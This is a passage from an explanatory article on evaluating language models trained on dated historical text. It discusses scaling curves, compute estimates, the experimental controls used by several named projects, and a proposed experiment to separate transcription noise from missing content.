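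### What a curve adds to a score

Testing models of several sizes helps with all of these problems. A score of 5% from one model could mean that the ability never develops or that it is just starting to. Five models whose scores rise from 1% to 5% as size increases rule out the first possibility. A flat curve may still reflect gaps in the corpus, since Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks did better on new combinations only when the training tasks covered the parts well enough.

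A pair of curves can also show what kind of handicap a dated model has. If its text only makes learning less efficient, for example because of transcription errors, its curve should look like the web model's shifted to the right, reaching the same scores with more computation. If the corpus lacks something the test requires, the curve should level off at a lower score however large the model becomes. The most useful data of this kind for old text come from Levine and colleagues, who trained pairs of models in runs ranging from roughly 10¹⁷ to 10²² operations. On coding, the vintage curve was still rising slowly at the top of that range, so the experiment doesn't settle whether or where it levels off.

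The next point on the curve would come from the larger model that Levine and colleagues were training in April 2026, which they described as "GPT-3-level" and hoped to release that summer. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, fifteen times as many as talkie. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much computation would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Levine and colleagues estimate that their corpus could grow to well over a trillion tokens. In mid-September 2026, their project page still listed the model as a future release and gave no scores. Yakura and colleagues, in a paper that month, still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest historical models.

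### Controls for a fair comparison

A good study of a dated-corpus model needs four controls. Researchers should train modern twins at several sizes, on text as noisy as the dated model's. The tests should cover things people knew at the time, in language they used. Both the dated and modern models should go through the same sealed post-training, with no modern model writing or judging the answers.

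| Study | Twins at several sizes | Matched noise | Period-appropriate tests | Sealed post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | Yes | No, though a separate experiment measured the effect of noise | Partly: a filter removed anachronistic questions | No: Claude models judged answers and took part in training conversations |
| TypewriterLM | No | No | Yes, including HellaSwag rewritten in period prose | Mostly: Claude wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers |
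| GPT-1900 | No | No | Partly: old physics puzzles, but modern prompts | No: modern models wrote training pairs and judged answers |
| DatedGPT | Partly: twelve yearly versions of one size | Not needed, since all the text comes from the web | Yes: news headlines from known years | Mostly: a vocabulary rule limits answers to each year's pages |

DatedGPT controls best for size and text quality because its versions differ in little except their cutoffs. But even its earliest version, with a 2013 cutoff, was trained on text that covers nearly every subject and procedure a reasoning test would use. The design is therefore good for measuring lookahead bias but poorly suited to testing whether a model can reason about things absent from its training. Old text does lack whole subjects, but it differs from web text in so many other ways that the effect of the missing subjects is hard to isolate.

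None of the three historical models has a twin trained on equally noisy text. Researchers could fill that gap at a small scale by training four models of one design on clean and damaged versions of both old and modern text. Software could add errors to the modern text at the rates found by comparing human and machine transcriptions of the same old pages. If each model had 300 million parameters and trained on 6 billion tokens, the four runs together would take about 0.2% of the computation used to train talkie. The main obstacle is probably finding enough human-transcribed old text for the clean version.

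The four scores would separate most of the explanations in this section. If all four models failed a test, the likely cause would be their size or budget, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with larger models. If only the two damaged versions failed, the cause would be transcription. If both models trained on old text failed and both trained on modern text passed, the cause would be either what the old books left out or how the test was worded, and rewording the test in period prose could help show which.
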